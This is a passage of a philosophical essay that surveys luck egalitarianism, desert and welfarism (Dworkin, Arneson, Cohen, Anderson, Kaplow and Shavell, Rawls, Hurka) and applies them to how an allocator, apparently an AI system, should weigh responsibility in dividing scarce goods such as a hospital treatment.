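Someone who would treat Ann before Bill may think that Bill should bear the consequences of a risk he knowingly took, without thinking that he deserves to be ill. Luck egalitarians build a theory of justice on this thought. They hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. They start from equality and accept departures from it when people's own choices explain them. To apply this view, an allocator has to know how each person came to be badly off.

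### Brute luck and option luck

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished brute luck from option luck, and most luck egalitarians rely on this distinction. Brute luck is the outcome of risks a person did not choose, and option luck is the outcome of deliberate, avoidable gambles. An article in Boston Review gives the example of two pedestrians hit by a truck. One is hit on a crossing when the truck runs a red light, which is bad brute luck. The other is hit while jaywalking, which is bad option luck because the jaywalker took an avoidable risk.

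Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, rejects equality of welfare and argues for equality of resources. He imagines castaways on a desert island who each get the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for the island's resources. The division is fair if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle, which he calls the envy test. Some castaways can then become richer than others without injustice, since one who works harder or plants riskier crops does only what the others could have done. Lecture notes from Pomona College compare two people who place the same bets in a casino. If one wins and the other loses, the loser has no complaint, because both began with equal resources and took the same gamble.

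Insurance lets people turn brute luck into option luck. Nobody chooses to go blind from a genetic condition, but if suitable cover was available at a reasonable price and someone declined it, that person gambled on staying well, and ending up poorer than those who bought it is bad option luck. However, the rich can buy policies that the poor cannot, and nobody can insure against a disability they already have. Dworkin therefore asks what cover people would have bought from an equal starting point, and uses the answer to set compensation for disability and lack of talent.

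Many cases mix the two kinds of luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* describes a farmer with two options, one with a 75% chance of losing the crop to cold and the other with a 70% chance of losing it to flooding. Suppose the farmer picks the first and the cold destroys the crop. The farmer could have avoided that risk, but the choice added only five percentage points to the chance of losing the crop, so most of the loss is bad brute luck. An allocator who recorded only that the farmer "chose the risk" would badly misjudge this case.

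### Responsibility without desert

On Dworkin's view, a gambler who calculates the odds carefully, stakes only what she can afford and wins may keep her winnings, since others could have made the same bet. She need not deserve them through effort, contribution or any virtue beyond prudence. Conversely, suppose a rescuer runs into a burning house to save someone and suffers burns that are expensive to treat. By Dworkin's definition, the burns are bad option luck because the rescuer could have stayed outside, even though few people deserve help more.

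In *Responsibility, Desert, and Justice*, Knight points out that people can judge conduct as responsible or irresponsible by several standards, including self-interest, whereas desert is always moral. A teacher who turns down a comfortable school for a badly paid post in a poor country may be irresponsible by the standard of prudence, but it would be wrong to call the teacher undeserving. A concentration camp guard who never leaves his post is a responsible guard, but that doesn't make him deserving.

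A person can also deserve a good outcome without being responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor saint who trips over a gold nugget. The saint might well deserve to be rich but is not responsible for finding the gold. A believer in desert could therefore be pleased to see the saint keep it all, while a luck egalitarian would see the find as good brute luck that makes others worse off by comparison.

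To deal with the rescuer, the philosopher Nir Eyal proposes that people should bear the bad consequences of a choice only if it was at least somewhat wrong. On this view, an employee who comes out as gay at work, knowing that some managers will hold it against him, would also have a claim to redress. He could have avoided the disadvantage by keeping silent, but he did nothing wrong. But losing one's savings on a harmless bet isn't wrong either, so the loser would now have a claim on people who kept theirs. The proposal also requires an allocator to judge whether conduct was wrong, which luck egalitarians had seemed able to avoid.

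A further question is why equality should be the starting point. The philosopher Susan Hurley imagines two people stranded on separate islands, one fertile and one barren. If somebody ships fertiliser to the barren island, the two become equally well off, but neither controlled that outcome any more than the earlier inequality. Equality can therefore be as much a matter of luck as inequality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the natural reply that luck is not meant to justify equality. Luck egalitarians already think equality matters, and they use the distinction between luck and choice to decide which inequalities are acceptable.

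### Equal opportunity and equal access

Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, accepts that people should answer for their choices but thinks welfare is a better measure than resources. He defines welfare as the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences a person would have after calm and fully informed reflection, which is close to the measure in the AI objective. He nevertheless rejects equality of welfare, because two people with the same tastes, abilities and resources can end up at different levels of welfare through gambling, or because one of them devotes her life to saving whales at the expense of her own interests. A person who ends up worse off in these ways need not have done anything wrong, but cannot ask others to make up the difference.

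Arneson proposes to equalise opportunity for welfare. He pictures each person's possible lives as a tree of choices, with a probability for each result. Opportunities are equal when everyone's best course of choices has the same expected welfare, everyone's second-best course does too, and so on. Suppose two people can each take a safe job worth 60 units over a lifetime, or start a business with an even chance of 100 or 20, which also has an expected value of 60. If one takes the job and the other's business fails, the gap of 40 units is not unjust. A third person whose best option was worth only 40 has a complaint, even though he ends up better off than the failed entrepreneur.

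In a 1995 postscript, Arneson withdrew his original claim that any remaining inequality would be within people's control. Two people might make the same prudent choices and stand side by side when lightning strikes one of them. A stricter principle would require equal welfare, not just equal prospects, for everyone who behaves as prudently as one could reasonably expect. But under that principle, the result of a fair bet between two equals who both wanted to make it would also be unjust. An example from Brian Barry counts against requiring only equal prospects. If nurses in a class-ridden society secretly swapped babies at random, everyone would have equal prospects at birth, but the society would still seem unjust. Arneson calls the choice between the two principles a tricky matter and leaves it open.

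In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) argues that neither resources nor welfare alone is an adequate measure of disadvantage. He describes a man who cannot move his legs and needs an expensive wheelchair. Egalitarians would give him one without first asking how unhappy he was, even if he turned out to be very cheerful. This is a problem for anyone who counts only welfare. The same man can move his arms better than most people, but doing so causes severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. Egalitarians would supply the medicine too, and anyone who counts only resources has trouble explaining why, because the man has no lack of ability to make up for.

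Cohen thinks help is justified in both cases because the man could not have avoided the disadvantage and cannot now overcome it. He calls his principle equal access to advantage, where advantage includes welfare and resources. He prefers "access" to "opportunity" because a weak person may have the same opportunities as a strong one and still be unable to use them. If someone could not have avoided a disadvantage but could overcome it now, he thinks others should pay towards overcoming it, unless just compensating the person would be cheaper. Cohen admits he has no systematic way to combine the different kinds of advantage into one figure.

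| Principle | What should be equal | What people answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Equality of resources | Goods, with compensation for disability and lack of talent | Their tastes and ambitions, and gambles they could have avoided |
| Equal opportunity for welfare | Prospects of satisfying one's considered preferences | Voluntary choices and negligence, allowing for unequal ability to choose |
| Equal access to advantage | Access to both resources and welfare | Disadvantages that reflect genuine choice |

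### Expensive tastes

The principles differ most visibly when one person needs more than another to be equally satisfied. Suppose A and B divide 100 units of some good into shares a and b, which give A a satisfaction of √a and B a satisfaction of √b/2. Their satisfaction is equal when √a = √b/2, so A gets 20 units and B gets 80. Total satisfaction is greatest when one more unit would add the same amount for either person. This requires 1/(2√a) = 1/(4√b), so A gets 80 units and B gets 20.

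| Aim | Units (A, B) | Satisfaction (A, B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal satisfaction | 20, 80 | 4.47, 4.47 | 8.94 |
| Equal units | 50, 50 | 7.07, 3.54 | 10.61 |
| Greatest total | 80, 20 | 8.94, 2.24 | 11.18 |

How B came to need so much makes no difference to these calculations. B might have spent years learning to enjoy only the best wine, or might have arthritis. An AI system that maximised total satisfaction would give B 20 units either way, so it would make someone with arthritis worse off for having it. One that equalised satisfaction would give B 80 units either way, so it would leave A with less even if B needed more only because of a taste B had worked to acquire.

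The standard example of a cultivated taste is Dworkin's Louis, who deliberately acquires refined tastes and then needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Dworkin and Cohen both oppose subsidising him, Dworkin because a subsidy would give him more than a fair share of resources, and Cohen because Louis chose to develop the taste.

Dworkin's and Cohen's reasons lead to different policies even when a disadvantage is unchosen. In another of Cohen's examples, Paul loves photography and Fred loves fishing, and only fishing is cheap. Paul has always hated fishing and could not have helped it. Dworkin has no reason to help him, since Paul could afford to fish as easily as Fred does. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, much as towns subsidise leisure centres.

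The same disagreement affects how A and B should share the 100 units. Suppose B began with A's tastes, when a fair division was 50 units each, and then deliberately acquired the expensive taste. B's satisfaction falls from 7.07 to 3.54, but the division stays at 50/50 under all three principles. If B had no choice about the taste, equal opportunity for welfare supports 20/80, while equality of resources still supports 50/50. Cohen would give B more than 50 but might stop short of 80, because a 20/80 division leaves A with only a quarter of B's resources, and he counts resources as a form of advantage too.

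Cohen uses a case like this to argue for including both measures. Jude needs less money than other people to be content. Then he reads Hemingway and acquires a taste for bullfights, so he needs more than before, though still less than everyone else. According to Cohen, equal opportunity for welfare would keep Jude poor, since he could have remained easy to please, while equality of resources would give him a full share. Cohen thinks Jude should get enough to travel to Spain but may have to accept somewhat less than others. He is uneasy about this solution because it combines two measures that he doesn't know how to weigh against each other.

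Dworkin exempts cravings from his rule about tastes and treats them as handicaps. He defines a craving as a taste that a person wishes not to have because it interferes with the life they want. Cohen objects that some people with cravings never reflect on them enough to form that wish, and it seems unfair to help them less. Most lovers of rare and costly music also don't wish to lose their taste for it, and regret only that it is expensive. Cohen suspects that our sympathy really depends on whether the person could help having the taste. We would feel less sympathy for a music lover who had ignored a wise teacher's warning. If someone offered him a free and harmless cure, he should be able to have it whether he was glad or sorry to lose the taste.

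The philosopher Thomas Scanlon used an example about religion to show that choice can't be the whole answer. A believer whose faith makes him feel guilty did not choose his upbringing, but it would be odd for him to seek compensation for the guilt. Cohen responded by amending his principle so that people have a claim only for unchosen disadvantages they would choose not to suffer. The believer has no claim under this principle because he thinks he ought to feel guilty and would not choose otherwise, whereas the music lover would happily keep the music without the expense. Arneson makes a similar point about two tribes whose ceremonies use different plants. If the price of one plant rises steeply, members of the tribe that uses it can ask for a larger subsidy without disowning their religion.

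*Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (Knight 2009) reports that Cohen later dropped the view that chosen disadvantages never merit compensation, making an exception for expensive tastes that rest on a judgement about what is valuable. Louis may then be owed compensation after all, at least if he sought out claret because he judged it to be truly better. Dworkin later argued that a welfare-based luck egalitarianism either collapses into plain equality of welfare or depends on an indefensible account of luck. *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* replies that he has shown neither.

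Cohen seems to have the stronger argument on pain and disability, because it's hard to believe that justice requires relieving a person's stiffness but not the pain that comes with it. But his amendments make the principle harder to apply. An allocator would need to know whether B chose the taste, whether B could change it now and would want to, and perhaps whether it rests on a judgement of value. The allocator can't learn any of this by measuring how strongly B prefers wine.

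### The objection from harshness

In 1999 Elizabeth Anderson objected that luck egalitarians would abandon people to the results of their mistakes. In one case, an uninsured driver crashes recklessly and is terribly injured. His injuries count as bad option luck, so luck egalitarians seem to have no reason of justice to save him. She makes a related objection about parents who give up paid work to care for their children and foreseeably become poor. Hospitals face a version of this problem when patients have helped cause their own illness.

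Luck egalitarians need not think that the driver deserves to die, but their view can be harsher toward the driver than one based on desert. Knight argues that someone who cares about desert can support helping the driver, because responsibility for a dreadful situation isn't enough to rule out relief. Death is far worse than anything most people deserve for careless driving. But if justice corrects only unchosen disadvantages, the size of the loss doesn't give the driver a claim to help.

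Anderson holds that equality concerns how people stand towards one another, and that everyone should have what they need to take part in society and politics as an equal, regardless of why they lack it. Luck egalitarians have tried to meet the objection without giving up their concern with choice.

One way to justify helping an injured driver who was careless is to treat equality as only one value among several. Cohen says that people should be as equal as possible, subject to whatever limits other values impose, and he allows that we may owe help in charity to someone who has no claim to it in justice. On this view the careless driver gets an ambulance, though a careful driver with the same injuries has a stronger claim. But Cohen does not say how much stronger, and some will feel that the careless driver is owed rescue and should not have to depend on charity.

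Arneson's later work combines responsibility with priority for the worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a gain has more moral value the worse the person's life would otherwise be and the more the person deserves it. Suppose a unit of benefit is worth 3 to someone whose life would otherwise contain 20 units of welfare and 1 to someone whose life would contain 60, and that carelessness reduces the value of a benefit by a fifth. A unit given to the careless driver at 20 is then worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, compared with 1 for a careful person at 60, so the driver comes first. A careful person at 20 would come before the driver, because the unit would be worth 3.

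On Arneson's view, responsibility always counts but decides the outcome only when people are in similarly bad situations. That seems about right for an injured driver. But Arneson's second weight is a weight for desert, which makes the view a desert-adjusted theory with a preference for helping the worst off. It therefore also faces the problem of turning conduct into a number.

Other luck egalitarians guarantee a minimum. The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan applies the distinction between luck and choice only to goods beyond what people need to meet their basic needs. Below that level, in his view, common humanity requires help whatever the person did. The driver would therefore get help, but how much responsibility matters depends on how high the minimum is. If it includes good housing, health care and work, people are guaranteed most important goods whatever they do, and choice has little left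 to affect. If it is low, Anderson's carers may be above it and still be much worse off than they should be. A high minimum also lets someone who is repeatedly foolish pass the cost to others each time, which Arneson considers unfair.

A two-level version tries to base the minimum on responsibility itself. The first level covers basic rights and needs, which people can claim however they behave. The second covers wealth and other advantages, where people's choices affect what they can claim. The argument is that nobody can fairly be held responsible for their choices without some education, freedom and security. This is a good reason to give everyone these things at the start of adult life, but a weaker reason to replace them for someone who has thrown them away. Defenders add that a fixed rule will lead to fewer mistakes, because people who design an institution have more time and information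 than officials who judge one case. The strength of this reason depends on how badly the officials would judge.

The two-level version is less protective than it first appears, because responsibility may still break ties when scarcity is absolute. An allocator with a single course of treatment for Ann and Bill faces such scarcity, so if both would gain equally, Bill's recklessness could count against him even though treatment is a basic need.

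Another approach shares the losses from risky choices among the people who make them. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne thinks justice permits a state to tax good option luck and compensate bad, as long as it announces the rules beforehand. If many people start businesses that are equally likely to yield 100 units or 20, taking 40 from each winner and giving 40 to each loser leaves everyone with 60. Vallentyne thinks justice requires such a scheme only when it makes people's initial opportunities more valuable, as it might if they greatly dislike risk. Dworkin objects that anyone who wants a safer life should have to give up the chance of large gains to get it. Full pooling takes that chance away even from people who wanted it.

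Knight (2012) argues in *Distributive Luck* that egalitarians should oppose inequalities that result from gambles (option luck) as well as those from brute luck. He reasons that two people who take the same gamble have exercised their responsibility in the same way, so it is arbitrary for one to end up rich and the other poor. His view still allows different incomes for someone who works and someone who chooses to play tennis all day, because they made different choices.

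Compulsory insurance is the most practical form of pooling. If one driver in a thousand crashes each year and treatment costs 50,000, an annual charge of 50 per driver pays for everyone's care. The scheme still holds people responsible for their choices if non-drivers pay nothing and dangerous drivers pay more, but not if all taxpayers contribute equally. Of the four replies, pooling best combines charging people for risky choices with helping those whose risks turn out badly. But someone must identify and price the risk in advance, and drivers' payments can't provide a second treatment on a day when only one is available.

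### Luck in the capacity to choose

Some people, through no choice of their own, find it much harder than others to foresee costs or resist temptation. Arneson therefore holds that equal options are enough only if people are equally able to understand and act on them, or are themselves responsible for any difference in ability. Otherwise, people with weaker abilities must have better options to make up for the difference. In a postscript, he imagines a prudent choice that depends on a calculation one person does easily and another cannot do at all. Society can compensate for such differences with money, but also with guardrails at cliff edges, compulsory saving for old age and perhaps bans on dangerous drugs.

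In the simplest case, people differ only in willpower. Opportunities are then equal if everyone who made the same sincere effort would have the same expected welfare. Arneson says that in practice it is hard to separate the willpower people were born with from the self-control they worked to acquire. John Rawls had argued against rewarding effort on similar grounds, because more gifted people are likely to try harder and there seems to be no way to discount for their better fortune. Cohen answers that if people deserve some credit for their effort, the difficulty of measuring how much does not justify giving them none.

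The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a problem besides measurement with an example of four people who differ in effort and in talent, which we can assume is pure luck. The example also specifies how much effort each would have made with the opposite level of talent.

| Person | Talent | Effort | Reward | Effort with opposite talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Low | Low | 10 | High |
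| Beatrice | High | High | 30 | Low |
| Claude | Low | High | 20 | High |
| Dorothy | High | Low | 20 | Low |

If only actual effort counts, one way to remove the influence of talent is to give Adam and Dorothy 17.5 each and Beatrice and Claude 22.5 each. Adam can then complain that he would have worked as hard as Beatrice if he had been born with her talent. If rewards instead follow the average of actual and hypothetical effort, Claude gets the most, Adam and Beatrice tie, and Dorothy gets the least. Beatrice can then complain that she works as hard as Claude but gets less because of what she would have done in other circumstances. *Equality of opportunity* (Roemer, 2002) is part of a line of work that tries to turn equal opportunity into a formal rule, and any such rule must specify whether hypothetical effort counts.

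The problem extends to every choice if we accept that something is a matter of luck whenever its causes are. Every choice has causes, and if we trace them back far enough, we reach events before the person was born. Nobody would then be responsible for anything. As Arneson notes, if determinism rules out responsibility, equal opportunity for welfare is equivalent to equality of welfare. B would then get 80 of the 100 units even after cultivating the taste on purpose.

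Dworkin argues that, whatever philosophers conclude about free will, people cannot plan or judge their own lives without distinguishing what they chose from what merely happened to them, and that justice should make the same distinction. Knight replies with the case of Sandy, who is unemployed because of a disability, and Tony, who lost his jobs by turning up late. If we knew that Tony could not have acted otherwise, he might still blame himself, and it might even be useful for people to keep blaming themselves. But Knight argues that it would be unfair to cut Tony's benefits and not Sandy's when neither was responsible.

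Cohen accepts that his principle may leave us "up to our necks in the free will problem" but does not think this is a reason to abandon it. He thinks we can often manage without a complete solution, because choices can be more or less genuine. The more a person knew when choosing, for example, the less cause they have to complain about the result. If B was about half responsible for the expensive taste, an allocator might take the midpoint between 50/50 and 20/80, giving 35 units to A and 65 to B. Allowing for partial responsibility makes the principle less harsh, but someone would have to learn enough about B's upbringing, knowledge and self-control to justify the word "half", and many people would reasonably resent the inquiry.

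## The case for leaving desert out

Giving weight to desert or responsibility makes an allocator's work harder, because it requires facts about people's pasts and a way to weigh them. Welfarists think this extra work is pointless. They agree that rewarding effort and punishing crime is usually wise, but only because of the effects on people's welfare. In their view, a system that measured everyone's welfare accurately over a long enough period would already account for whatever is sound in appeals to desert.

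### Principles as rules of thumb

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defended welfarism against an objection from Sen. Sen had argued that taking food from a well-fed person for a hungry one could affect both people's welfare in exactly the same way as letting the hungry person torture the well-fed one, so a welfarist would have to judge the two alike. Ng replied in *Welfarism* (1981) that the ban on torture is a good principle but not a basic one. Torture damages people's attitudes and social harmony, so keeping the ban makes people better off in the long run.

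Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, suggests several ways to find out whether a principle is basic. He has rights in mind, but the tests work for desert too. One is to keep asking why. Someone who thinks hard workers should earn more may explain that otherwise few people would work hard, which is an appeal to welfare. Another is to look at conflicts between principles. A radio station in Melbourne sacked a broadcaster for racist comments while acknowledging the principle of free speech, and Ng thinks we can decide consistently how much racism is too much by considering the damage to welfare. A welfarist could settle the case of the two puzzle makers by asking which way of giving credit does more good.

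Ng also looks for cases where following a principle would lead to disaster. Suppose the Devil offers everyone ten more years of life in exchange for becoming sterile. If people have a right to make whatever contracts they like, they may all accept, and humanity will die out in about a century. Ng argues that anyone who would suspend the right in this case can't have thought it was independent of welfare.

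Desert can give way to a large enough gain in welfare without being a disguised form of welfare, because a principle can have weight without having absolute weight. Kagan's discount for fault, for example, puts Bill behind Ann when he would gain 10.1 units but not when he would gain 13. Ng rejects the view that several things matter in themselves, but leaves his argument against it to another paper. If asked why repeatedly, a believer in desert eventually has nothing to add to "because she earned it", just as Ng has nothing to add once he reaches happiness.

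He does offer a positive argument for counting only happiness. In a world with no beings able to feel happy or miserable, he thinks, nothing would matter morally. He infers that in a world like ours, things matter only through their effects on such feelings, because anything that could matter without affecting them should also matter in the world without feelings. But someone who believes in desert can accept the premise and reject the inference. Nobody in the world without feelings can be happier or less happy than they deserve, so we can't learn from that world whether desert matters in ours.

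Ng's better argument is that most objections to welfarism confuse ultimate values with considerations that matter only for their effects. We learned our attitudes to recklessness in a world where reckless people often relapse and where excusing them may encourage others. When a philosopher tells us to assume that Bill won't relapse and nobody will hear of the case, we may still react as if those dangers were present. Ng adds that our sense of justice may partly have evolved because it helped our ancestors survive, which doesn't guarantee that it makes people happy now.

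This gives some reason to distrust a slight preference for Ann, though it can't show that the preference is mistaken. Concern for other people's welfare probably evolved too, and Ng doesn't think that discredits it. He can also accept that Bill behaved badly, because he judges motives and consequences separately. A well-meaning rescuer whose clumsy method kills someone, for example, had a good motive but caused a bad result. Ng denies only that a bad motive affects how good the consequences are.

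Ng's welfarism also differs somewhat from the AI objective of satisfying preferences. He thinks happiness is what ultimately matters, and he respects mistaken preferences mainly because overriding them would do more harm. His argument therefore supports satisfying preferences only insofar as it makes people happy.

### A theorem about making everyone worse off

Blackorby and colleagues derived welfarism partly from Pareto indifference, which a believer in desert can reject without much embarrassment. The Pareto principle is harder to give up because it applies only when everyone is better off. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, restate and defend a theorem they had published in 2001. It concerns methods that give every complete description of the world x a number W(x), higher for better worlds. Suppose that:

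- W does not depend only on how well off individuals are.
- W is continuous in some good that everyone wants more of, so a small enough change in how much of it people have changes W only slightly.

Then there are two possible worlds such that W ranks the first above the second even though everyone is better off in the second.

Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, explain the proof without symbols. If W depends on something besides welfare, there must be two regimes, which they call Fair and Unfair, in which everyone is equally well off but W ranks Fair higher. For example, wrongdoers might compensate their victims in Fair, while in Unfair they pay higher fines and social insurance compensates the victims, so that nobody is better or worse off. A third regime, Unfair-II, is the same as Unfair except that it costs slightly less to run, and everyone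 gets an equal share of the saving, perhaps a penny. Everyone is then better off in Unfair-II than in Fair, but if the saving is small enough, W still ranks Fair higher because W is continuous.

Kaplow and Shavell think that anyone who takes fairness seriously has to accept continuity. Without it, a billionth of a cent for each person could outweigh any amount of unfairness. Continuity doesn't require fairness to count for much, and the proof still works if the exchange rate between fairness and costs is a trillion to one.

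The theorem applies to theories that adjust welfare for desert. Take a milder form of the fit formula, in which the gap between welfare w and desert d counts for less than welfare itself:

value = w − k|w − d|, where k is between 0 and 1

If the deserved level d stays the same, each extra unit of welfare adds 1 + k units of value below d and 1 − k above it. With k = 0.5, those amounts are 1.5 and 0.5, so every gain makes the outcome better. In the simple fit version, k is 1, so gains above d add no value.

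Problems arise when how much people deserve differs between options. Suppose everyone in a society is alike, and compare three options.

| Option | Welfare per person | Desert per person | Value per person, with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| C | 11 | 30 | 11 − 9.5 = 1.5 |

These options correspond to Fair, Unfair and Unfair-II. Everyone is better off in C than in A, but C scores much lower because people in C deserve far more than they get. C would rank above A only if they each had more than 16.67 units. Multiplying welfare by desert also leads to conflict, in the opposite direction. People who deserve 30 and have 10 score 10 × 30 = 300, while people who deserve 10 and have 11 score only 11 × 10 = 110, though the second group is better off.

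Few people would choose A over C for their own children, and it's hard to see for whose sake anyone should prefer it. One could insist that C is worse because its people get little more than a third of what they deserve, but they deserve more than the people in A only because they have lived better lives, and they are also happier.

### When the past is already fixed

A hospital choosing between Ann and Bill never has to compare options like A and C. Bill has already taken his risk by the time they need treatment, so what each patient deserves doesn't depend on who gets the treatment. When desert is fixed, every gain raises the formula's value, so the option it ranks highest can't be worse for everyone than another available option. The hospital can therefore give Ann priority without violating the Pareto principle.

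Kaplow and Shavell's definitions allow this. They say they place no formal limit on principles for distributing welfare, and that one could even "give more to Joe because he is tall". A principle could therefore also give more to people because they are cautious. The theorem doesn't rule out such principles, though Kaplow and Shavell think the spirit of their other arguments would rule out many of them.

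The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden and the legal scholar Howard Chang made a related objection in 2003. In social choice theory, welfarism imposes two requirements. Choices within a society must depend only on its members' welfare, and the way they depend on it must not vary between societies because of other facts. Kaplow and Shavell agree that their proof establishes only the first requirement unless one adds further assumptions, which they also find compelling. But they reply that ordinary ideas of fairness already violate the first. Someone who thinks punishments should fit crimes will prefer a regime where they do to one where they don't, even if each person is equally well off in both.

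That is true of punishment, but not of the desert formula once people's pasts are fixed. Each person's d is then a constant, and only welfare can make one option better than another. The formula therefore meets the first requirement. It fails only the second, because it would rank the same levels of welfare differently if Ann had been the reckless one, as people who believe in desert think it should.

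The conflict can return when an allocator chooses between policies rather than between patients. A system that runs for years will influence how people behave, so different policies may lead people to deserve different amounts. If one policy would lead to A and another to C, a designer who used the formula to choose between them would pick A. Feldman also counts having had too little in the past as a basis for desert, so an allocation can change what people deserve later. A designer could avoid the problem by using desert only to divide goods among people who have already acted, and choosing policies on other grounds. But that would give up Feldman's aim of including desert in the value of outcomes generally.

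Kaplow and Shavell have a simpler argument that needs no assumption about continuity. Suppose everyone is in the same position, as when all drivers face the same costs and are equally likely to injure someone or be injured. A rule that gives higher overall welfare than another must then be better for every person, so any principle of fairness that favours the other rule makes everyone worse off. They think such cases are especially important because, under both the Golden Rule and Rawls's veil of ignorance, people must judge principles as if they might be in anyone's position.

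In the hospital case, suppose everyone in town is equally likely to end up as Ann or as Bill. A rule of treating the cautious patient gives each person an expected gain of 10 ÷ 2 = 5 units, while treating whoever would gain more gives 10.1 ÷ 2 = 5.05, so everyone has better prospects under the second rule. But people who care about responsibility will ask why the chances are equal. If nobody can influence whether they end up like Bill, then being like Bill is bad brute luck, and a luck egalitarian has no reason to put him second. If the chances are equal because everyone is equally prone to recklessness, the cautious-first rule does lower each person's expected gain by 0.05 units, and its defenders have to say that fairness justifies the loss.

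### Chang's replies to the theorem

Before joining Fleurbaey and Tungodden, Chang argued in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) that fairness and the Pareto principle are compatible. In a rejoinder to Kaplow and Shavell, *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (Chang, 2000), he points out that the theorem needs to assume both continuity and independence. Independence means that how two options compare can't depend on whether a third is available.

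If we drop continuity, an allocator could compare total welfare first and consider people's pasts only to break ties. This rule would never make everyone worse off, but it would help Ann only when the two gains are exactly equal. Kaplow and Shavell say they would not take seriously a notion of fairness that mattered only then, and most people who believe in desert would probably agree.

Chang's other proposal gives fairness much more weight. People have a right to the fairest available option, but they can waive it by unanimously agreeing to an alternative. A saving of a penny each would then justify unfairness only if everyone preferred the saving. Chang thinks this would in practice lead to nearly the same choices as following the principle of fairness directly, because searching for alternatives that everyone would prefer takes too many resources.

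Kaplow and Shavell object that Chang's proposal can produce circular rankings. In the first regime of their example, one very rich man lives well, everyone else is close to starving, and nobody's rights are violated. A second regime takes a cent from him through a trivial violation of his rights and makes everyone else much better off. A third violates no rights but leaves him much poorer, and the others do better than in the first regime though not as well as in the second. On Kaplow and Shavell's reading, Chang must prefer the first regime to the second because of the rich man's right, the second to the third because everyone is better off in the second, and the third to the first because it improves welfare.

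Chang answers that no reasonable theory of fairness would let a man's trivial right outweigh other people's starvation. That deals with the example, but under his theory the choice between two options can still depend on a third. Suppose an allocator ranks Ann ahead of Bill, then reverses the order because a third patient has arrived, even though it won't treat that patient. Ann could reasonably ask why the third patient's arrival affected her place. Chang is right that logic alone doesn't require the choice to be independent of the third option, as Kaplow and Shavell concede, but without that independence an allocator's decisions would be hard to justify to patients.

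### Rawls on unearned advantages

Even if the Pareto principle leaves room for desert, people may not deserve enough for it to matter. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that nobody deserves their natural talents or the family they were born into. He had similar doubts about rewarding effort, since willingness to try depends partly on a fortunate upbringing. He concluded that people don't deserve the larger incomes their advantages bring, and can claim only what the rules of a just society have led them to expect.

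According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler reads Rawls as rejecting only "prejusticial" desert, meaning desert that exists before we have settled what justice requires. On this reading, people do deserve what just principles would give them, and this can be a reason to criticise existing institutions, but we can't use what people deserve to work out what the principles are. An AI designer who accepted this view would have to decide on fair rules for allocating something before asking who deserved it.

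The philosopher Robert Nozick replied that people can deserve something without deserving everything that made it possible. A pianist who practises for years may deserve applause even though she did nothing to deserve her hands. Hurka adds that her talent would benefit no one if she chose not to use it, so it is appropriate to reward her for the whole contribution. This is less convincing when two people make the same choice and one contributes far more because she is more talented. Her choice explains why she contributes at all, but not why she contributes more than the other person.

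Hurka also thinks the argument from luck can't support Rawls's full position. Rawls allowed that criminals may deserve punishment in a way that workers do not deserve income, yet luck affects punishment too. If two people intend to commit murder and bystanders happen to restrain one of them, only the other deserves to be punished for a crime. Hurka asks why luck should rule out deserving a salary if it doesn't rule out deserving years in prison. One could answer by giving up desert in both cases, so the objection works only against people who accept desert in one case and reject it in the other.

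Scheffler defends the distinction between punishment and economic distribution without relying on luck. He thinks what a person deserves depends only on facts about that person, which suits punishment, but whether an economic share is just depends on everyone else. A worker's contribution depends on what others contribute, the value of a talent depends on how many people have it and how many want it, and paying one group more affects the rest. He concludes that it makes no sense to assign incomes based on facts about individuals.

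Hurka accepts nearly all of these observations but denies that they count against desert. He thinks people deserve income for their contribution and effort, and he measures contribution by how much a person's work adds to the satisfaction of other people's preferences, given what everyone else does. This definition already includes the connections between people that Scheffler describes. Hurka counts everything unpleasant about the work as effort, including training and risks to health.

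Hurka calculates deserved income by multiplying contribution by effort. Someone who works hard at counting blades of grass contributes nothing, so they deserve no income for it. Someone whose skin painlessly gives off a pleasant scent also deserves none, because that takes no effort. If a worker's contribution doubles while their effort stays the same, their deserved income doubles too. If the two measures were added instead, a worker who deserved $10 an hour for contribution and $10 for effort would go from $20 to only $30 when their contribution doubled.

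On Hurka's view, these measures determine how incomes should compare, not how high they should be. The same work earns less in a poor economy than in a rich one, and he sees no difference in desert between the two economies as long as each divides income in proportion. He points out that when one sports star gets a large raise, equally good players demand the same, though nobody had complained that the old salaries were too low in themselves. It is also hard to name a correct income for one worker. If pay should exactly compensate for effort, nobody could be better off by working. If it should equal the market value of what a worker produces, we have no independent way to criticise what the market pays.

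This is a good answer to Scheffler about wages, but it is less help in using desert to decide who gets a hospital bed. Hurka follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in saying that what a person deserves must suit the reason they deserve it. Hard work can make someone deserve money, and virtue makes someone deserve happiness, but neither obviously makes anyone deserve medicine. A single course of treatment also can't be divided proportionally. And since Hurka's theory gives no absolute level of deserved income, it provides no value of d for the fit formula.

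### Doubts about free will

Free-will sceptics reject desert more completely. They deny basic desert, the idea that a person deserves blame or hardship simply for having knowingly done wrong, regardless of whether blaming or punishing would do any good. The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that nobody can deserve anything in this way. People act as they do because of the way they are, so to be ultimately responsible for their actions they would have to be responsible for the way they are. They would then have to have chosen their character on the basis of an earlier one, which they would also have to have chosen, and so on without end. Random choices would not help, since nobody controls a random event.

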